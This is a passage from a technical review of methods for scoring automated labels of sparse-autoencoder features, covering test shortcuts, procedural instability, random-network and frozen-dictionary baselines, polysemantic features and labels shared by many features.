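A larger test helps only a little. The detection test that Paulo and colleagues use has 100 random silent texts, which raises the chance of including at least one "2001" to about 10%. Even if the test includes one, a single wrong answer in 200 would lower the score only from 100% to 99.5%.

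*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of measures. It ran two checks on 18 measures, testing whether removing correct labels from the data or adding false ones lowers a measure's score. Several common practices failed, including mixing top and random texts and measuring recall alone. The AUC, which is the chance that a random firing text ranks above a random silent one, also failed. Like accuracy on a balanced test, it doesn't depend on how rare the firing texts are.

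The figures from Huang and colleagues are for labels that the 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote for single neurons in an old model, so they don't estimate how good labels for SAE features are today. But the argument about rare texts applies even more strongly to SAE features, because they fire on so little of the corpus.

### What a scorer can get right without the label

Part of a label's score may come from shortcuts created by the way a program assembled the test. Chen looked for them in 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. The program marked as many tokens in each silent text as were active in an average firing text, but in firing texts it marked only the tokens with at least 30% of the maximum activation. Silent texts therefore had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 in firing texts.

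A rule that ignores the label and only counts the marks in each text gets 96.9% right, averaged over texts where the feature fires and texts where it is silent. The language models that scored these runs saw the labels and got 83.8%. The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen gives it the number of marks in silent texts. But a similar rule without that information still got 90.2% on another 500 features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

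The position of the activation is also easy to predict in Neuronpedia's stored texts. They are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the texts where the feature fires, its activation peaks on the ninth token. Predicting activity only on that token gives an average simulation score of 0.732. By comparison, Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored 0.478 on texts of this kind using the labels.

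When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that both kinds of text had similar marks, the counting rule dropped to 49.9%, which is chance, while the score from Llama 3.1 70B barely changed. This suggests that Llama's score didn't depend on the counting shortcut. Jev also scored 0.331 on new texts without the position shortcut, but only 0.013 when Chen swapped the labels between features. So labels do carry information about when features fire. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 doesn't show this by itself if a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher on the same test. Chen's remedy is to publish the result of the best such rule beside every score.

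Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts change which features score higher than others. But the test covered only 49 features, and it did not detect even a shortcut that Chen had added on purpose.

### How much the procedure moves the score

Researchers often use average label scores to argue that one type of SAE is more interpretable than another. That argument holds only if the scores depend more on the SAE than on incidental choices in the procedure, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they don't.

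Van der Ben and colleagues scored features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and varied one choice at a time. They used four corpora, five random draws of the examples, two labelling models and three rewordings of each label. They also compared three types of SAE with everything else fixed. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they measured purity, which is high if the feature's strongest activations fall on texts that clearly express the label.

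Choices in the procedure accounted for more of the variation in all four scores on both models than the type of SAE did. In the full breakdown, the type of SAE accounted for 0 to 3% of the variation, except for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15% and the choice of corpus accounted for 46%. The main text gives slightly different percentages that support the same conclusion.

The next table uses the intraclass correlation to show how well individual features kept their scores. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the choice changes, and around 0 if a feature's score under one choice does not help predict its score under another. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor. Each cell lists the value for Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B.

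| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, but its stability was also poor when the corpus or the draw changed. Fuzzing had poor stability in every row, and its score changed even when only the label's wording differed and the meaning stayed the same.

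Some of the instability across corpora may be legitimate, since a feature for web text may have little to respond to in computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is weak. The explanation also can't account for the effect of the draw. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical labels, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

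Average scores can stay stable even when the scores of individual features do not. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four corpora. But for simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. This is a problem for anyone who uses these scores to choose which features to study.

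There is reason to think a more careful procedure would do better. Van der Ben and colleagues tested each label on about 20 texts, while Paulo and colleagues use 200. With 20 texts, chance alone moves a score by around 0.1, about as much as the features' detection scores differed from one another. In their simulation prompt, Van der Ben and colleagues also asked for one number per text instead of one per token, which left few numbers to correlate. The average simulation score over 239 features changed from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws. Luck that affected each feature separately would have averaged out over so many features, so something else probably differed between the draws.

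The fuzzing result also calls for caution, because the experiment may show mainly that this study's version of fuzzing doesn't work. Its fuzzing scores on Pythia-160M averaged 0.53 to 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so there was little signal that could have been stable. Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76 in their main setup, and their fuzzing scores agreed with people's ratings better than any other score did.

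The study shows that small tests and single draws support only weak conclusions, though they are tempting because they take less work. A gap of two or three points between two SAEs, measured on one corpus with one draw, is not evidence that either is better. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and reporting how well the results agree. They used the same scorer throughout, so changing it would add to the variation they found.

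### Harder texts, and scores without labels

Choosing the silent texts more carefully can improve the tests. For example, a feature might fire on "bank" only in passages about rivers but be labeled "the word 'bank'". Randomly chosen silent texts rarely contain the word, so the label would score almost perfectly. Silent texts about bank accounts would reveal the error.

Paulo and colleagues propose using the SAE itself to find such texts. Features with similar directions tend to respond to similar things, so a good source is text on which a neighbouring feature fires and the feature in question doesn't. This also helps test identification, because a label that is equally true of the neighbour will lead the scorer to flag the neighbour's texts. Earlier work that Paulo and colleagues cite found that a significant fraction of labels don't distinguish between similar features. However, scores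 become harder to compare because they depend on how close the chosen neighbours are, and they still don't measure precision on ordinary text.

A more radical proposal is to leave out the label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that a feature is interpretable if people can tell its activating examples from other texts, even if they can't put the pattern into words. In their intruder test, a judge sees five short texts and has to find the intruder, a text on which only other features fire. The feature being tested fires on the other four at a similar strength. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

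Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 56 features from SAEs trained on a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest tenth of activations. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. No label score in the earlier work agreed this closely with human ratings, although the people and the models in that work did different tasks.

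They also tried a version that takes much less compute. A small model converts texts into vectors, and the score measures whether the vectors for a feature's examples are close together. It did little better than chance except on the strongest activations. The vectors mostly capture what a text is about, while a feature often depends on one token in it.

The intruder test doesn't use a label, so it supports none of the five claims about one, but it helps explain a bad score. If a judge can easily find the intruder but the label does poorly on detection, the labeller missed a pattern. If the judge can't find the intruder either, a better labeller is unlikely to help. Machine judges may underestimate interpretability on this test, since Paulo and Belrose mostly found the features more interpretable than Claude did.

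## Good scores from random networks and random dictionaries

A label score of 0.85 means little until we know what the same procedure would give where there is nothing to find. Scores are usually compared with guessing, but beating guessing only shows that a label carries some information. To conclude that a language model learned what the label describes, we also need to know how labels score on a network that never learned anything, a comparison case that statisticians call a null.

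*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations shown. A scan covers so many places that some will match by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

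A correction for chance removes that kind of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes it from a harder problem, where a result is well above chance but no better than the result from a randomised network. A correction for chance can't remove this effect, because it is real but doesn't come from training. Label scores have the same problem, since a good score could come from structure in the text, from what the language model learned, or from what the SAE learned. Testing each possibility requires its own null.

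### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs from trained and random language models. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model size they used from Pythia, a family of open models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

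| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Noise with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Fully randomised | The same kind of noise | The same kind of noise, fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Trained | New noise every time a token occurs |

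The control is easy to misread because it uses the trained network, but it gives that network no usable text. The word "papers" enters as a different random vector each time it appears, so no feature can track it.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features. It then scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, in which it judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the score curves for the trained network and the three random ones overlap across layers, while the control stays near chance. Heap and colleagues found similar results with detection and, on two of the smaller models, with SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

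Random networks scored relatively low among the smallest models, and the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the models grew. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues, who studied a one-layer model in 2023, found that label scores did distinguish trained from random weights. With 100 features per SAE, a small gap in the large models could have gone unnoticed. Only the 70-million-parameter model has error estimates from several random seeds.

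### Why random networks get good scores

Text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most places, and a random network doesn't destroy that. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros that records which words or properties are present, and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions are new but the list z is unchanged, so an SAE trained on the output can still find a feature that fires on "papers". Real layers also apply functions such as ReLU, and in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers of this kind seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues did not determine which of the two effects matters more in Pythia.

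Their sample of features from the largest model fits this account. It has nine features from the three random versions, and each feature's strongest examples all share one active token. One feature fires on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. Another fires on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

The labels on these nine features are worse than one might expect from their scores, and only two of them name the token. The "trainers" label starts with "Nouns denoting people who train others". A feature that fires on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark" got a label about individuals or entities with authority over something. The labeller gave a meaning to what was only a string of letters to the network. A labeller that wrote "the token 'Stark'" would presumably score higher, so better labelling might raise the random networks'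 scores rather than reveal that the networks are random.

What did separate the networks was how many different tokens each feature fires on. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If p_t is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

when measured in bits. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks the average entropy rose with depth, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it tended to be lower, and their features did not become more complex with depth.

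High entropy is a sign of learning only when the feature's label also scores well. The control had consistently high entropy, but its labels explained almost nothing. In random networks, the more tokens a feature fired on, the worse its label did. Only the trained network also had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels.

Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness. A feature that fires on "color", "colors" and "colour" has an entropy above 0 but isn't abstract. One that fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers depends on context, yet its entropy is 0. Heap and colleagues don't present entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

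SAE researchers responded quickly to the first version of the work. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one argued that the scores are similar because random networks still yield single-token features, which are the easiest to label. Another, quoted in the thread, blamed the evaluation methods and bet that features from random networks are "qualitatively much worse". The thread also describes an earlier inspection by Bricken and colleagues of features from a random one-layer model. They found many that fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and could not make much sense of the rest.

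These replies are probably right about the features, but they don't fix the problem with the score. If single-token features can give a random network the same average score as a trained one, we can't use the average to tell which network learned something. Heap and colleagues hardly disagree with the replies, since they explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

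A label such as "the word 'papers'" can still be a true description of when a random network's feature fires, so fit and coverage may both hold. But a good score doesn't show that the network learned the concept. An auditor with a "deception" feature should first check that it fires on more than words like "deceive", because a random network could also have a feature for such a word.

### Dictionaries with random parts

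Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and interfered with the SAE instead. They built three baselines, each with one component held at or near random values while the rest trained as usual:

- In the frozen decoder, each feature adds a fixed random direction to the rebuilt vector, and the SAE learns only when to add it.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
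- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when features fire are random. The SAE learns a threshold for firing and what each feature adds.

In the summary figures, the baselines scored about as well as fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder produced the baseline scores for interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder produced the one for probing. The main text gives the baseline interpretability score as 0.88.

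The interpretability score is accuracy on a balanced detection test, for which GPT-4o mini writes and scores labels for 200 features of each SAE. The probing test finds the single feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and tests a classifier using only that feature. The editing test replaces feature values on a word like "Paris" with values from "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

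The table gives the results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

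No baseline matches fully trained autoencoders on every test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to match the spread of real activations, so they aren't purely random. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, its probing score was 0.669.

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so those without a significant difference are weak evidence of a tie. "Match" is too strong a word for these results, though many of the gaps are small.

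The editing score also has a high baseline. An edit that does nothing scores 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for leaving the other facts alone, which averages to 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and still got 0.485. On the later Gemma layer, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, including the fully trained ones, so the ties there are almost uninformative. The middle layer is more informative, and the soft-frozen decoder scores about as well there as the fully trained SAEs.

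Probing picks the highest-scoring of 73,728 features in the Gemma dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with so many to choose from, some will correlate with any given property by chance. A good probing score for the best feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE isolated the property.

### How random the baselines are

A label usually describes when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder. In the soft-frozen baseline, the encoder trains freely, and only the directions that features add are restricted. So the baseline's interpretability score of 0.87 is for features whose firing patterns were trained, not random.

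The frozen encoder is the fairer null for labels, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, compared with an average of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen dictionaries still produced some labels that sound abstract, such as "names of sports teams". Gemma is trained, so its activations already group related words, and a random direction can pick up part of such a grouping. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise found that random directions in BERT produced patterns people could recognise. Gemma may well have learned about sports teams, but that doesn't make the feature one of the model's own units.

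The soft-frozen directions are also less random than the name suggests. Let d₀ be a feature's random start and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The feature can move to

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 u

This direction has a cosine of exactly 0.8 with the start, as the rule requires, and a cosine of 0.6 with u. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.021. A soft-frozen feature's cosine with a useful direction can therefore be about 29 times as large as is typical by chance.

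Korznikov and colleagues argue that alignment is practically impossible. They calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the random starts is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This result rules out a feature reaching the true direction itself, but not the partial alignment of 0.6.

They also tried stricter limits, and the results answer part of this objection. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a feature's cosine with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction can be at most 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. So features don't have to move far to get these scores, although 0.31 is about 15 times the typical chance value.

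Ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their starting directions early in training. After 10% of training, one such SAE had an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, while its directions still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that most of an SAE's performance comes from small adjustments. It equally suggests that the soft-frozen decoder resembles a partly trained SAE, which would make its good scores less surprising. The experiments show that common scores are insensitive to large errors in a feature's direction, but not that a random dictionary is as good as a trained one.

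### Finding directions that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true directions in Gemma, if there are any. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by building artificial activations from known directions. The SAEs had the advantage of using the true numbers in their settings, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. The researchers counted a direction as recovered if some feature had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

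In the more realistic version, some directions were active in about 1 in 16 samples and others in fewer than 1 in 300,000. Three of the four SAE types recovered 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on each input, recovered 43%. In the simpler version, every direction was active in 1 in 160 samples. TopK then recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK and another popular type, JumpReLU, found only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

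TopK's near-perfect result shows that the directions could be recovered from the data, so the other types failed in the simpler version because of their method. A separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features gave the same ranking. In that benchmark, the average cosine between a true direction and its closest feature was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.50 for the others.

Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless doubt that TopK's advantage holds in real language models, because frozen versions of TopK score close to the trained version on Gemma. I don't think this follows, for a reason they give in their own argument.

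If we can't tell from these scores whether an SAE has found the true directions, we can't conclude from a tie that TopK found none of them.

The artificial test may be harder than the real task in one respect. With 20 directions active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 add noise of about 0.44 to a reading that should be 1. By the same calculation, 160 random directions active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would add about 0.26. But the artificial directions are active independently of one another, unlike real properties of text, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery no easier.

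These failures are especially concerning for safety work because the SAEs mostly missed rare directions, and many of the things an auditor looks for are probably rare in ordinary text.

### Scores measured against a null

One remedy is to build the null into the score. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for SAEs trained on image models. They match features to attributes that people have marked in the images, such as a striped belly on a bird, and compute the F1 between the two. Because a larger dictionary offers more candidates and so better matches by luck, they subtract what an untrained SAE achieves:

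adjusted score = F1 of the trained SAE − F1 of an untrained SAE

They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matched features switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. In their sanity checks, only these two measures reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries improved the matching but tended to do worse on the image pairs, so a better match did not always mean that a feature followed the attribute itself.

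An untrained SAE is easier to beat than the baselines from Korznikov and colleagues, in which most of the SAE is still trained, so a trained SAE could outscore an untrained one without beating those baselines. The method also needs human annotations, which exist for bird plumage but not for most of what a language model might represent.

Better nulls won't help much if the scores are noisy. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the measures in SAEBench by repeating them with new random seeds, testing them on synthetic SAEs with known answers, and checking whether they could separate SAEs at different stages of training. Two of the measures failed more than one of these checks. Even the most reliable measure, a form of probing, was poor at separating variants of the same type of SAE. Some of the near-ties between trained and frozen SAEs may therefore reflect measures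 that miss differences rather than equally good dictionaries.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new type of SAE, using several seeds where possible, and comparing the scores on each measure separately. This is practical for small models, since each of their SAEs took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. But the scores are averages, and someone relying on one label needs to know about that particular feature. A more direct check would be to train an SAE on a randomised copy of the language model and look for a feature that fires on the same texts as the labelled one. If there is one, the label may still be accurate, but the firing pattern is no evidence that the model learned the concept.

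## Features with several meanings and labels shared by many features

Reading a label as a feature's name assumes that the feature has one meaning and that no other feature shares it. If a feature labelled "deception" also fires on card games, an auditor who sees it fire can't conclude that the model was being deceptive. If forty features in the dictionary fit the label "deception", an auditor can't conclude much from seeing that one of them didn't fire, because any of the other 39 may have fired.

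### Why strong activations look cleaner than weak ones

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. Whether a labeller notices both depends partly on how strongly the feature fires on each.

For each feature, an SAE's encoder measures how far the model's activation points in a certain direction. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the model's own directions overlap, so an encoder direction that matches one property will also pick up a little of others. Suppose it matches the direction for Socrates exactly and has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the direction for Los Angeles. If both properties occur at strengths of up to 10, the feature can reach 10 on Socrates but only 4 on Los Angeles, so the strongest examples are all about Socrates. But if the corpus mentions Los Angeles 20 times as often,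 about 95% of the texts on which the feature fires are about Los Angeles. A labeller who sees only the strongest examples will write "Socrates", which is wrong for most of the texts on which the feature fires.

The SAE could prevent this with an offset of −4, which would keep the feature from activating on Los Angeles. But the feature would then miss faint mentions of Socrates, so training has to balance one error against the other.

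A weak activation may have several causes, because properties that each overlap slightly with the feature can add up to produce it. Bricken and colleagues examined an Arabic-script feature whose weakest activations were mostly on other text, which fits this explanation.

Someone who studies what a feature contributes can reasonably treat weak activations as noise, since they add little to the rebuilt vector. But this is risky for an auditor who counts every activation as a hit, because most activations are weak.

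### Why a label that lists unrelated things scores well

Now suppose the feature fires equally strongly and often on Socrates and Los Angeles. In a detection test with 100 firing and 100 silent texts, the label "mentions of Socrates" correctly matches half of the firing texts and all of the silent ones, for a score of 75%. The label "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" scores 100%.

The longer label's high score is justified because the label correctly states when the feature fires, but the score doesn't show that the feature has one meaning. Zhang and Wang point out that a feature with five unrelated triggers can score as well as a feature with one, as long as the label lists all five. They conclude that label scores alone can't support the claim that an SAE's features are monosemantic. Their conclusion seems right, and it applies to any test that only checks predictions.

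They also argue that a yes-or-no test can fail to show that a label leaves out one of a feature's triggers. If the feature fires on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample of 1,000 tokens will contain neither trigger about 90% of the time. The label "mentions of Socrates" then gets a perfect score because the sample has no mentions of Socrates and the feature never fires. This objection is sound for purely random samples, but it doesn't apply to detection as Paulo and colleagues run it, because the feature fires on half of their texts.

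Limiting the length of labels only partly prevents them from listing several meanings. Zhang and Wang told their labeller to use at most 15 words, in part to discourage lists, but its labels averaged about 23 words. Even a strict limit of 15 would allow "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles", which has six.

### Giving one feature several labels

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) propose giving each feature five labels. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations, converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its content, and groups the vectors into five clusters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each cluster using the 20 excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. A weaker second meaning can therefore get its own label if its excerpts form their own cluster.

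OpenAI previously listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

Kopf and colleagues test a label by having a language model write texts that match it, then comparing the feature's activations on these texts and on control texts. The AUC is the chance that a matching text activates the feature more strongly than a control text, so an AUC of 0.5 means the label does no better than chance. The table compares PRISM with earlier methods that write one label per feature.

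| Units | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| SAE features, GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Part of the difference between 0.64 and 0.85 for GPT-2 XL comes from picking the best of five labels, which raises the score even if the labels are worthless. Kopf and colleagues measured this effect by giving neurons labels that belonged to other neurons. The best of five wrong labels scored 0.65, about the same as one label written for the right neuron. So 0.65 is a fairer baseline for the 0.85, and the remaining gain of 0.20 is still large. At least one of the five labels usually describes the neuron well, but the average label is no better than one from OpenAI's older method.

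For SAE features, even the best of five labels is no better than a single label. This may be because these features have fewer meanings, which would make extra labels redundant. PRISM's five labels for a Gemma feature were more alike than those for a feature in the other models, which supports this explanation. But labels that score near chance may not describe the feature, in which case their similarity is weak evidence of how many meanings it has. PRISM also picks 512-token excerpts by their average activation, which works poorly for a feature that fires on a single word.

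Clustering could also make a simple feature look complicated. For example, the feature from Heap and colleagues fires on the word "trainers" in texts on three unrelated subjects. Sorting these texts by content would probably produce three clusters, and a labeller might then write three unrelated labels for a feature with one trigger. PRISM marks the most active tokens in each excerpt, so a careful labeller could notice the shared word, but the labeller is given only one cluster at a time.

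### Whether the most active features are the most mixed

A feature with several meanings does more damage if it accounts for much of the SAE's activity. Zhang and Wang measure this with dominance, which is a feature's share of the total activation on a given token:

ρ_i(x) = |f_i(x)| / Σ_j |f_j(x)|

A feature's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation, so three features active at strengths 6, 3 and 1 have dominance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its mean dominance is the average over many tokens. Mean dominance varies widely between features. In dictionaries of about 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. A test on a few hundred random features will probably include none of them.

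DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) ranks features by mean dominance, divides them into four equal groups and samples 20 from each. Mistral 7B, a small language model, writes a label for each feature from its 20 strongest texts, without being given the activations. The same model then uses the label to rank three new texts by how strongly the feature should fire on them. One text comes from each of the high, middle and low parts of the feature's activation range. The score is the share of 20 such rankings that are exactly right. Random guessing would get one in six right, or about 17%.

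Zhang and Wang ran DAME on more than 600 SAEs. Features in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest, and they scored lower than the rest in 65.2% of the SAEs. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it persisted when they compared features that fire about equally often. The average gap also persisted when they tried a second labeller and a second judge on six SAEs.

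But the 2.3-point difference is small and doesn't appear in all SAEs. Dominant features did 6.3 points worse in one large family of SAEs for Pythia, but 2.7 points better in the SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 Small. Two of the seven SAE types showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang suspect this is because their SAEs of those types had too many features active at once, which spreads dominance across many features.

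A low DAME score also doesn't show that a feature has several meanings. A label such as "the word 'Socrates'" may be accurate but not help rank two texts that both contain the word. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that good predictions are only indirect evidence of a single meaning, because DAME doesn't count a feature's meanings.

Better evidence comes from their artificial data, where they knew all 128 underlying concepts. For each feature, they measured the difference between its correlations with the best-matching and second-best-matching concepts. In 71 of 105 SAEs, this difference was significantly smaller for dominant features, so these were less clearly tied to one concept. They did not use a language model for the scoring. However, real language models may not have concepts like the artificial ones.

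Dominance measures a feature's activity inside the SAE, not its effect on the model's output. It therefore doesn't establish that dominant features contribute most to the model's computation, as Zhang and Wang say they do. The results still give researchers a reason to check the labels of very active features separately, because a good average over the whole dictionary could hide poor labels among them.

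### Different labels for similar features

Dominant features also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang call two features redundant if the directions they add to the rebuilt vector have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter is redundant with 1.64 times as many features as the average active feature is.

Such pairs don't necessarily fire on the same text. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where both features were silent. The model's score for the word "aim" rose by an average of 0.56 with the first direction and 0.61 with the second.

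Zhang and Wang call this sharding. Accurate labels would mention articles for one feature and possessives for the other, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that both push the model's output in a similar way. The causal test shows that sharding can happen, but it covers only one pair and one output word, so it doesn't show how common sharding is. In a broader analysis, 21.5% of pairs with similar directions fired at largely separate positions, which is consistent with sharding but doesn't establish it.

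### How much a shared label leaves open

Conversely, several features can share the same label, which McCann calls descriptive collision. The 722 features that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand have only 235 distinct labels. Of these features, 82.1% share a label with at least one other, and 101 are labelled "plural nouns".

McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Picking one feature out of N takes log₂ N bits. If n_a features share label a, someone who has read that label still needs log₂ n_a bits to find the right one. Averaging this remainder over all features and subtracting it gives the information that the labels supply:

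I(F;A) = log₂ N − Σ_a (n_a/N) log₂ n_a

Here F is the feature, A is its label, and the sum runs over the distinct labels. With 722 features, log₂ N is 9.50. The label "plural nouns" contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101, or 0.93 bits, to the sum. The next table breaks down the rest.

| Label | Features | Bits left open |
|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 101 | 0.93 |
| "plural animate nouns" | 36 | 0.26 |
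| "promotes singular verbs" | 25 | 0.16 |
| 103 other shared labels | 431 | 1.50 |
| 129 labels used once | 129 | 0 |
| Total | 722 | 2.85 |

The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among 2^2.85, or about 7, equally likely candidates. The 2.85 bits are an average, and labels differ widely. A label used once leaves one candidate, while "plural nouns" leaves 101 and accounts for a third of the missing information.

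The reported counts don't quite add up. McCann lists 470 features from Gemma 2 2B and 277 from Pythia 70M, 747 in total, and mentions only one duplicate. That leaves 24 features unaccounted for, too few to change the overall findings.

### How the labelled features were chosen

The 722 features are not a random sample, which makes these figures less alarming. Marks and colleagues were looking for circuits, which are sets of connected features that together produce a behaviour. Most of the circuits they present concern subject-verb agreement. They searched both models for the features that most affect the choice between verb forms such as "has" and "have" in four kinds of sentence, and labelled what they found. The circuits for two of these kinds of sentence share more than 85% of their features. According to the page for their code, they mainly use their file of Pythia labels to draw circuit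 diagrams, where a short name is enough.

A search for features that help a model match verbs to subjects will turn up many that respond to plural nouns. Of the 15 most common labels in McCann's list, 13 concern grammatical number, and they cover 307 features, or 43% of the total. The other two, "she" and "he", probably come from another circuit in the same work, for a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. A random sample from a dictionary would almost certainly contain a smaller share of plural-noun features.

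The labelled features may also be unusually easy to describe. Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate features from Pythia, and the workers found features in circuits more interpretable than randomly chosen features.

The average of 7 candidates also pools two models and describes neither well. McCann reports that the labels supply 61.8% of the needed information for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia. By the formula above, that leaves about 10 candidates for Gemma and 3 for Pythia.

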